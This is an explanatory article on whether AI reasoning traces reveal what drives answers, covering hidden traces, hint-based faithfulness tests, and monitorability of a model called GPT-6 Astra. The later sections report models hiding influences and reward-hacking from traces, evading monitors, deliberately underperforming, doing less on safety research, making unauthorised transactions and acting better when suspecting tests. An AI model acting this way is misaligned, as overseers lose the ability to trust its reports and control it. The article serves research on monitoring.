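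OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as another reason for showing only summaries. A model's trace may include dangerous information that the model then leaves out of its answer. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss advises developers not to show raw traces to end users because they might contain harmful content or the developer's private instructions.

Showing a model's reasoning carries real danger, but a company doesn't have to hide all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full except for passages that Anthropic had redacted. Private instructions are harder to handle, because the user may need to know about them. If a shop has told its assistant to favour car seats in stock, a reasoning trace that mentions this would help a parent choosing a seat, even though it would embarrass the shop.

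The third argument is that if customers could read traces, a company would be tempted to train the model to write traces that customers like. The model might then learn to leave out signs of bad behaviour without behaving any better, and the company would lose a way to detect it. OpenAI says it remains committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to its models' traces. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reported that OpenAI was monitoring GPT-5's hidden reasoning in live use for deception and harmful intent (AEI, 2025).

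Of the three arguments, only this one implies that hiding the trace could make it more informative. But only those who can read the trace benefit, which for now means the company. Outsiders must also trust that the company keeps its commitment, because they cannot observe its training. The argument is mainly against showing traces to customers, and it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a few researchers whose approval does not affect sales.

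### The case against

Customers pay for text they cannot read, which is the simplest complaint about hidden reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens billed are reasoning tokens, so the customer sees about 14% of the output. Anthropic and Google also charge for the full reasoning trace when they show only a summary of it or none of it.

A developer sees the number of reasoning tokens, as counted by the seller, but has no text to check it against. A company could fairly reply that customers are buying a good answer and can compare its quality with its price. People also pay lawyers for hours of work they never see, though a client can dispute a lawyer's bill and ask for the file.

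The more serious objection is that auditors cannot compare the summary with the trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* pointed out in 2025 that outsiders had few tools for judging whether a summary was faithful to the trace, and even fewer for judging whether the trace was faithful to what the model did. Suppose the summary of the car-seat answer mentions only crash tests. The trace may also have mentioned only crash tests, or the summariser may have dropped a sentence about the shop's stock. An auditor who finds by experiment that stock levels affect the recommendation would not know whether the model left them out of the trace or the summariser left them out of the summary. The full trace would show which happened, though traces can be incomplete too.

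*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes a compromise that gives different groups different access. Businesses that use AI for critical work would get full traces, researchers would get enough data to test interpretation methods, and regulators of high-risk systems could audit decisions.

A contract that forbids researchers to train models on the reasoning traces or publish dangerous passages would address most of the reasons for hiding the traces from them. Researchers could then measure how often summaries omit a factor that the trace mentions, and even a random sample of a few hundred conversations would be valuable. Giving businesses the same access is harder to justify, because there are many more of them and some compete with the company that built the model.

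If the company chooses both the researchers and the traces, it can pick a flattering sample or turn away critics. Other scientists could not repeat the work without the same access. The parent would still see only a summary, perhaps with a published error rate for summaries in general.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

Some assistants show a log of their actions, such as the searches they ran, separately from any account of their reasoning. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 and connected it to X, the social network Musk also owns. Within days, users noticed from its log that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

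Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log showed that Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza before it answered "Israel". Willison also got Grok to reproduce its system prompt and found no instruction in it to consult Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok did not search for Musk's posts.

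On 15 July xAI gave an explanation similar to Willison's guess. It said that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, because it identified itself as xAI's model, searched for statements by xAI or Musk so that it could match the company's position. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the new wording.

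The log is strong evidence of what Grok searched for. Without it, users would have seen a one-word answer and had no reason to connect it to Musk. But the log does not establish that his posts changed the answer, because Grok might have said "Israel" anyway. Willison noted that another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". This suggests that what Grok searches for may affect its answer, but testing the effect of Musk's posts would require many runs with them available and many with them blocked.

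The log also isn't enough to confirm xAI's account of why the model ran the search. When Willison reworded the question so that it no longer asked for Grok's own view, the search disappeared, which fits that account. If searches for Musk's posts stop appearing after the fix, Grok has stopped looking them up, but it may still have learned his opinions from posts in its training data.

A company can disclose a log of searches much more easily than a reasoning trace, because the log gives competitors little to train on and is less likely to contain dangerous material. If ChatGPT showed the parent the search queries that developers can already get, the parent could see whether ChatGPT had searched for crash tests.

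### Whether readers benefit

Even a complete trace would help users only if it made them better at judging answers. The few experiments on this are discouraging.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. People who agreed with the verdict and trusted the model more also tended to detect fewer errors. This correlation doesn't prove that agreement made them careless, but it suggests that a parent who already prefers Seat A will not read the reasoning for it very critically.

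Participants found omissions the hardest errors to spot. This is a particular problem for summaries, which leave things out to stay short. A reader who knows the facts can catch a false statement about a crash test, but nothing on the screen shows that a sentence about the shop's stock is missing.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested traces, summaries of traces, and explanations that a model writes after it has answered. Each group of participants saw a different kind of explanation. None of them could check the solution independently, roughly like someone asking for advice outside their own field. Traces and after-the-fact explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Summaries also did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

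Only a *dual explanation*, which presents the case for and against the answer, helped people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It can do this without revealing anything about how the model reached its answer. The parent might learn that Seat B did better in front impacts and reconsider, but still not know why the assistant chose Seat A.

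## Tests with planted hints

A reader of a reasoning trace cannot tell whether it omits something that changed the answer, because the reader does not know what to look for. Researchers therefore add a hint to a question, check that the answer changed, and look for the hint in the trace. This test requires a readable trace, so most of the results below come from open-weight models.

### The design and its arithmetic

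The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say C. The tester then asks the same question but adds that an expert professor believes the answer is B. If the model answers C again, or moves to A or D, the tester excludes the question. If it moves to B, the tester counts a switch and searches the trace of the second run for any mention of the professor. The hint usually points to a wrong option, so the model is unlikely to have switched because it solved the question better the second time.

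The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switches whose trace mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Most papers call this number a faithfulness rate, although a trace can mention a hint and still misstate what it did.

Suppose the tester uses 1,000 questions. The model switches to the hinted option on 200 of them, and 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint. The disclosure rate is 50/200, or 25%. This rate excludes the other 800 questions, so it does not show how easily hints sway the model. A model that switched on only 20 questions and mentioned the hint in five would also score 25%, but with 15 undisclosed influences instead of 150.

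Some of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, because answers vary between runs. A trace that omits a hint which had no effect has omitted nothing important. Switches to the remaining options give an estimate of how common this is. With four options, an answer that leaves C by chance can land on A, B or D. If 40 answers moved to one of the two options that the hint did not name, that is 20 per option, so about 20 of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well:

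50 / (200 − 20) = 27.8%

In general, with n options, s switches to the hinted answer, r switches to other options and m mentions:

corrected rate = m / (s − r/(n − 2))

This assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options and that their traces do not mention the hint. Models usually choose some wrong answers more often than others, so a more careful tester would also ask the question twice without the hint and count how many answers move to B. The correction matters most for weak hints. If only 30 answers had moved to the hinted option, 20 of them by chance, the hint would have caused only about ten of the switches.

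### Biased prompts and edited traces

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which added biased features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks for language models. Some prompts contained worked examples in which the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step explanations rarely mentioned it.

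In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested Claude models by changing the reasoning trace instead of the question. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the text, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the model probably did not need that part of the text. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the answer depended on the exact wording and not only on its meaning. The effects varied greatly from task to task. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Lanham and colleagues also found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger, more capable models.

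The two methods can give different results for the same trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one that runs through the trace and one that bypasses it. The second route exists because the model still has the whole prompt in its input when it writes the answer, so a hint can change the answer without affecting the trace. A hint can also change the answer by influencing the trace without being mentioned in it. For example, a shop's instructions might determine which crash tests a shopping assistant compares in its trace, and the recommendation might follow from that comparison. Editing the trace would then change the recommendation, which makes the trace look faithful even though it never mentions the shop.

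### Disclosure rates in reasoning models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic brought the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. For many individual hints, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* gives the rate as "well under 20%". Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

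Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for its final result during training raised disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned to exploit a flaw in how their training awarded points, a behaviour known as reward hacking, their traces mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

These rates are low, but older kinds of model, which were not trained to reason, do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often, even after a correction for false positives.

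Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on a larger sample of 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs in total. Young set the models to their least random mode, which reduces chance switches, and treated every remaining switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

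| Hint | What the model is told | Switches | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

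A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison. Across the other five hints, the rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

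DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge applied a broader definition of disclosure. The wording of the hints probably matters a good deal. Young's unethical hint was a direct instruction to use the stolen answer, and an instruction is more likely to be mentioned in a trace than a passing remark is.

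### From the trace to the answer

Users of commercial assistants see the answer but not the reasoning trace, so Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two separately for words connected with the hint. The study covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
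| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Almost nine out of ten traces referred to the hint, but only about a third of the answers did. The gap was widest for hints about a previous answer and narrowest for the professor's opinion, which models often repeated openly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an extreme case, with such references in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers.

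The study counts words, so both figures are rough. The list for consistency hints includes "consistent", and the list for metadata hints includes "source". Both words can easily appear in a long chemistry trace that never refers to the hint. The figure for answers is also limited because the prompt told models to select exactly one option, and a reply of "B" cannot mention a hint. In a separate study, described below, gpt-oss-120b often answered medical questions with a single letter. A shopping assistant that writes three paragraphs has more opportunity to disclose an influence, though it may have less reason to do so there than in its reasoning trace.

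### Hints about what the user prefers

A search assistant often receives clues about the user from stored memories or earlier messages, though rarely a note saying that the answer is B. It may adapt its answer to these clues. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models with open-ended questions. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model's input shows whether the user is liberal or conservative.

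The researchers put this clue, with the same wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how search results and stored emails reach the model. The clue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers counted a trace as disclosing the influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer, so mentioning the clue was not enough.

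All 15 models had lower disclosure rates for answers that followed the preference when the clue arrived through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Disclosure rates were also lower for raw material than for summaries.

A low disclosure rate does little harm if answers seldom follow the clue, so the researchers calculated a second number:

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − disclosure rate)

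If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a trace that mentions its influence, the other 40% don't, so the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. This share was higher for tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Gema and colleagues included a scenario only if the same model took no firm position on it without the clue. This removes many answers that would have matched the user's view anyway, but some can still match by chance because each question has only two sides. The researchers also wrote the tool call, and the models only continued from its result. A model that chose its own search might discuss what it found more fully.

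Asking for disclosure had limited benefit. When the system prompt told models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain its effect, the gap between the two channels narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because undisclosed influence rose for clues in the user's message.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a reasoning model from the search company Perplexity, and found a different drawback. When told to report any hints they noticed, the models did so in all trials of the main experiment, but in a control experiment they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. In another comparison, the instruction reduced correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%.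 The instruction may have drawn attention to the hints and given them more weight. Developers can also try to train models to disclose hints more often.

Mehta's headline figure is that models mentioned hints in only 20.7% of trials without such an instruction. GPT-5.2 did so in 2% and Perplexity's model in 8%. These figures include every trial in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so they are not disclosure rates in the sense used above. If a model works out what GDP stands for and ignores a false tag, its trace can omit the tag without leaving out anything that changed the answer. Mehta also searched for keywords in the models' responses, and OpenAI does not release GPT-5.2's raw trace, so the 2% describes only text that OpenAI chose to return.

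One result from the study is relevant to assistants that know their users. When a hint gave the belief of a user described as "usually correct", models followed it in 45.5% of trials, more often than any other kind of hint, and mentioned it in 43.6%. Mehta's abstract describes such hints as the least reported, but in the study's results models mentioned three other kinds less often.

### Are the written steps needed?

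Some researchers have taken Lanham and colleagues' approach down to single sentences. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 models to reason step by step, deleted one sentence at a time from the result, and asked for the answer again. *Necessity* is the share of deletions that changed the answer. They also showed the model each sentence on its own. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that alone led back to the original answer. The two combine into one score:

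score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A score near 1 means that every sentence matters and none is enough alone. A score near 0 means that the answer barely depends on any particular sentence.

Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer to medical questions after 1.7% of deletions of a single reasoning step. GPT-5.4 did so after 0.1% when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. On school mathematics, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters changed its answer after 91% of deletions. These rates need careful interpretation because a model can need written reasoning even when it can do without almost any single step. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps, yet deleting one step changed only 1.4% of its answers.

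Basu and Chakraborty's test does not establish their claim that reasoning like GPT-5.4's is "decorative". They showed the model the original question again along with the remaining sentences of its reasoning, so a capable model could solve it afresh. An unchanged answer shows that the model can manage without the removed sentence, but it may still have used that sentence the first time. Another sentence may also carry the same information. The researchers reply that a necessity of 0.1% would imply about 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which is implausible for a film review. That is a fair response on duplicate sentences, but it does not address the possibility that the model solved the question afresh.

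The high scores are doubtful too. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% on film reviews but a sufficiency of 1.6%. With the review available and only two possible answers, even random guessing would have recovered the original answer about half the time. Most likely, the scoring program could not read many of the replies and counted them as changed answers. The researchers had already found a scoring fault in their first program for a news-sorting task, which picked up category names that Claude mentioned in passing. Fixing it reduced Claude's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

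### Does a mention count?

After identifying which answers switched, researchers must still decide which traces disclose the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from the 12-model study. A search for set phrases gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the unclear cases, gave 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, looked for evidence that the hint was a reason for the answer and gave 69.7%.

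The classifiers disagreed much more on some types of hint than they did overall. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the phrase search with its panel gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. Of the 2,034 traces in that group, 883 passed the first test and failed the second, while two did the reverse. Agreement between the classifiers was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with 98.9% under one method and seventh with 68.3% under the other.

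In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and concludes that B is correct. The phrase search counts this as disclosure because the trace mentions the professor. Claude does not, because the model gives the chemistry as its reason. Young considers both readings defensible and recommends that researchers report the range.

The better reading depends on what the trace is for. If it should faithfully explain the answer, the stricter test is closer to right, since the model gave a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion and the chemistry probably didn't cause the change. If a monitor only needs a warning that an outside opinion may have influenced the answer, the mention is enough. Neither classifier can establish what caused the switch in a particular case, and Young had no human judgements to compare them with. The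 25% and 39% from the Anthropic study therefore aren't directly comparable with Young's 69.7%.

### METR's reply

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, replied to this research in August 2025, arguing that traces can be highly informative even when they omit a hint. A hint that names the answer takes no work to use, so a model can follow it without writing anything down. For complex reasoning, a model relies on earlier text to carry intermediate results forward, because it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the important steps should appear in the trace.

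*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites both METR and Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes work in which answers depended more on the trace when problems required more computation. On this view, the standard hint test uses the kinds of influence that a trace is most likely to leave out.

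The argument is strongest for the dangers that concern METR, such as a model that plans a complicated attack. It is less reassuring about shopping recommendations, because an assistant needs no more reasoning to favour a shop's own brand than to copy an answer from a professor. The argument also weakens as models need less written reasoning, a concern that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has made more pressing.

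Gema and colleagues measured how much a trace helps in the simple case. They asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers that followed a user's preference, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could see the question, the clue, the answer and the trace. Seeing the trace raised its score by at most 0.019 when the clue was in the user's message, and brought no detectable improvement when the clue came from a tool. The trace helped a weaker monitor in both cases, and by slightly more. For influences of this kind, the trace added little to what the monitor could work out from the rest of the conversation.

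### From exam questions to search answers

In a deployed search assistant, too, a trace that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 50% chance that a shop's preference affected the advice on car seats, and the trace does not mention the shop. If traces disclose such influences 70% of the time and never report them falsely, the probability that the preference affected the advice falls to 23%. If they disclose them 25% of the time, it falls only to 43%.

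The rates from these tests do not carry over to search assistants. Most of them come from questions with four options and one correct answer, where a single added sentence pushes the model towards a mistake. A search assistant writes open-ended answers from many pages, and the user wants those pages to influence the answer. Statements such as "the magazine rated Seat A higher" are therefore expected in its trace, and a high rate of them would not show whether the order of the search results also mattered.

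Tests with hints that point to wrong answers may also overstate how often models disclose what influenced them. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time on logic puzzles, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, an assistant's trace would be less likely to mention a source that was right than one that was wrong. The result is a reason to test helpful sources, but it comes from one model and 445 puzzles, which is too little to predict how other assistants would treat them.

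Models disclose a clue less often when it arrives through a tool. This is the finding most relevant to search, because web pages reach a model that way. It held for all 15 models that Gema and colleagues tested, and with a second judge from another company. But all the models were open-weight, and the clues concerned the user's views rather than the merits of a product.

An outside tester of a commercial assistant can still carry out the first half of the design by changing an input and checking whether the answer changes. For the second half, the tester has only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning trace.

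## GPT-6 Astra: less reasoning written down

A company can read its own model's whole reasoning trace, but it learns less from the trace if the model writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI reported such a change on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that monitors could detect less from Astra's traces than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

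Researchers track two abilities that could make a trace less informative. The first is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning before its answer. A model that can work this way may leave the steps that mattered out of its trace. The second is *trace control*, which OpenAI calls "CoT controllability". It measures how well the model can shape its trace when a user tells it to, for example by avoiding a certain word. A model with good control could, in principle, write a misleading trace.

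### Working without a trace

METR's argument that traces are most informative on difficult tasks depends on how the models' neural networks are designed, as the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains. These networks pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer builds on the results of the one below. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 steps that each depend on the last before it has to write a token, while a trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 such steps.

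But the number of layers doesn't determine how much a model achieves in those 100 steps, and training can improve that.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the improvement using mathematics competition problems. It asked models to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, and estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

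OpenAI also found that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models. This was true even on tasks that required an immediate number, where a model can't put its working in the answer instead. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning off, but even with it on, Astra leaves its trace empty or nearly empty more often than Sol does.

### What monitors could detect

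To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that introduced the measure, multiplies two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor detects 80% of the cases in which the hint had an effect and clears 90% of the others, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything detects every case in which the hint had an effect but clears none of the others, so it scores 0.

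In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning traces could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Astra's traces scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. According to OpenAI, most of the difference came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

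It remained on a few tests. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers. In its trace, Astra gave a reason that appeared independent of the opinion, much as models in the planted-hint tests justified an answer without mentioning the hint.

But Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A reader would therefore have learned more from Astra's answers alone than from Sol's, but less from its traces alone. In Young's study of open-weight models, by contrast, traces referred to hints far more often than answers did. Across all the tests, Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and answers, although OpenAI attributes some of those gains to flaws in the tests. Astra generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything.

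Astra's raw reasoning is also harder to read than Sol's. AISI could generally follow it, but found it more compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Outsiders who rely on summaries of the reasoning had less to work with, because up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

### Trace control before and after Astra

Six months before Astra's release, reasoning models could rarely control how they wrote their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary test question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score was the share of its traces that followed the instruction.

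OpenAI reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum from the accompanying paper, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI probably did not count as current. The models followed such instructions much better in their final answers, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. In one trace, GPT-5.2 acknowledged using a forbidden word, then used it four more times.

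OpenAI concluded that trace control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. It also said it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

To assess Astra, OpenAI compared reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer traces are harder to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In AISI's own test, the figures were 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. The percentages depend on the test, but both organisations found a large increase from Sol to Astra.

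In one example from the system card, Astra is asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything else. Its trace describes a quiet room with sunlight on a wooden desk and contains nothing about how it found the name, but its answer is correct. This question only required Astra to recall a fact, however. When OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, and asked it to solve them secretly, a monitor always detected the work.

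A model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning trace is therefore most worrying when it can do the task without the trace, for example, when a shopping assistant favours one brand.

OpenAI does not know what caused the increase in Astra's control. It rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. In the March study, the same kind of training had reduced a small open-weight model's control to less than a tenth of its earlier level. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the text of Astra's traces directly.

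Following an instruction to use lowercase letters is also very different from hiding misconduct, so OpenAI tested concealment separately. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on some tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in simulated sabotage tasks. In one test, simply telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace made the trace less informative. Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its trace usually detected sabotage but did not reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

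### Recurrent depth

Changing a network's design can also reduce its need for a trace. In *recurrent depth*, a network passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. A network with 100 layers that does this four times can take about 400 dependent steps per token. The intermediate results between passes exist only as activations, so they never appear in the trace.

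draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a report by The Information that Astra is a "looped transformer", another name for a network of this kind. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI denied that its architectural changes, including recurrent depth, had caused the fall in monitorability.

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that no architectural change specifically caused the increase in trace control. This leaves open whether the architecture helped Astra solve harder problems without a trace, the effect one would expect from recurrent depth.

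### The study of November 2026

On 10 November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reported OpenAI's research into the causes. The researchers measured how pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by models affected trace control and the ability to reason without a trace.

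For pretraining, the relevant quantity is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, and if it gave each one 1/2, its perplexity is 2.

Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a written reasoning trace. One plausible reason is that people leave out steps when they write, so a model that predicts their conclusions well has to work out some of those steps internally. draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and called on all leading AI companies to publish both figures for their models. The correlation can't isolate the effect of perplexity, because newer models usually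 differ in other ways too.

If better pretraining causes models to need traces less, the effect will be hard to avoid. A company could choose not to use recurrent depth, but the purpose of pretraining is to improve prediction. The study also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase trace control.

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without a trace may still write an informative one, and a model that can control its trace may never use that control to hide anything. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that in some tests models with more control were no better at avoiding monitoring. The study still concludes that the two measures together indicate more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through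 their traces.

Companies could slow this trend by using smaller models that write longer reasoning traces. Earlier OpenAI research, as Инк describes it, found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes a short trace. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, a considerable expense for a company that answers millions of questions.

### Safety research and capabilities research

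Astra completed about 10% of the items on the grading rubric when a research task was described as safety research, and about 16% when the same task was described as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Most of the traces showed no decision to do less.

The difference is 6 percentage points, but relative to the higher figure it is large:

(0.16 − 0.10) / 0.16 = 0.375

Astra completed over a third fewer items under the safety description. If the tasks were otherwise the same and the difference was not due to chance, the description affected how much work Astra did. Someone reading a single trace would probably have missed this, because a model that completes 10% of a difficult task appears to be struggling with it.

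OpenAI similarly says that when a model underperforms in safety research, it is hard to tell from its actions alone whether it was unwilling or unable to do better. The reasoning trace is supposed to help distinguish the two, but in most of these runs it did not.

The comparison doesn't show why the description mattered. Astra may have held back deliberately, or its training may have included more examples of good capabilities research. It may also have taken the word "safety" as a reason to be cautious and attempt less. Researchers would need a neutral version of the task to tell whether one description lowered Astra's effort or the other raised it.

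In separate tests, AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, and Astra rarely refused to help with it. Those findings are compatible with the lower completion rate, since a model can do less work without visibly damaging anything.

### Whether better behaviour makes up for it

OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because it treats a model's own good behaviour as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional one. Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model respects restrictions and deals honestly with users. In one test, the models received a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. In simulated office work, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and Astra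 in 6.8%. With instructions about when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. This is weaker evidence than the office tests, because OpenAI identified the misbehaviour from the models' traces. Astra's lower count could mean that it behaved better or that its traces contained less evidence of misbehaviour.

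Astra may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In the replayed tasks, its traces showed such suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, but a model could have suspected a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such suspicion in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high setting. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

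*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another critical post on LessWrong, argues that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign and questions OpenAI's claim that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning in its trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls it "extremely bad news" if the decline comes only from greater capability. A company can reverse a bad design decision, but it is unlikely to make its models less capable.

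OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their traces. In the system card, the company says it will not let monitoring weaken further beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well. It is investigating ways to read a model's activations and training that encourages informative traces.

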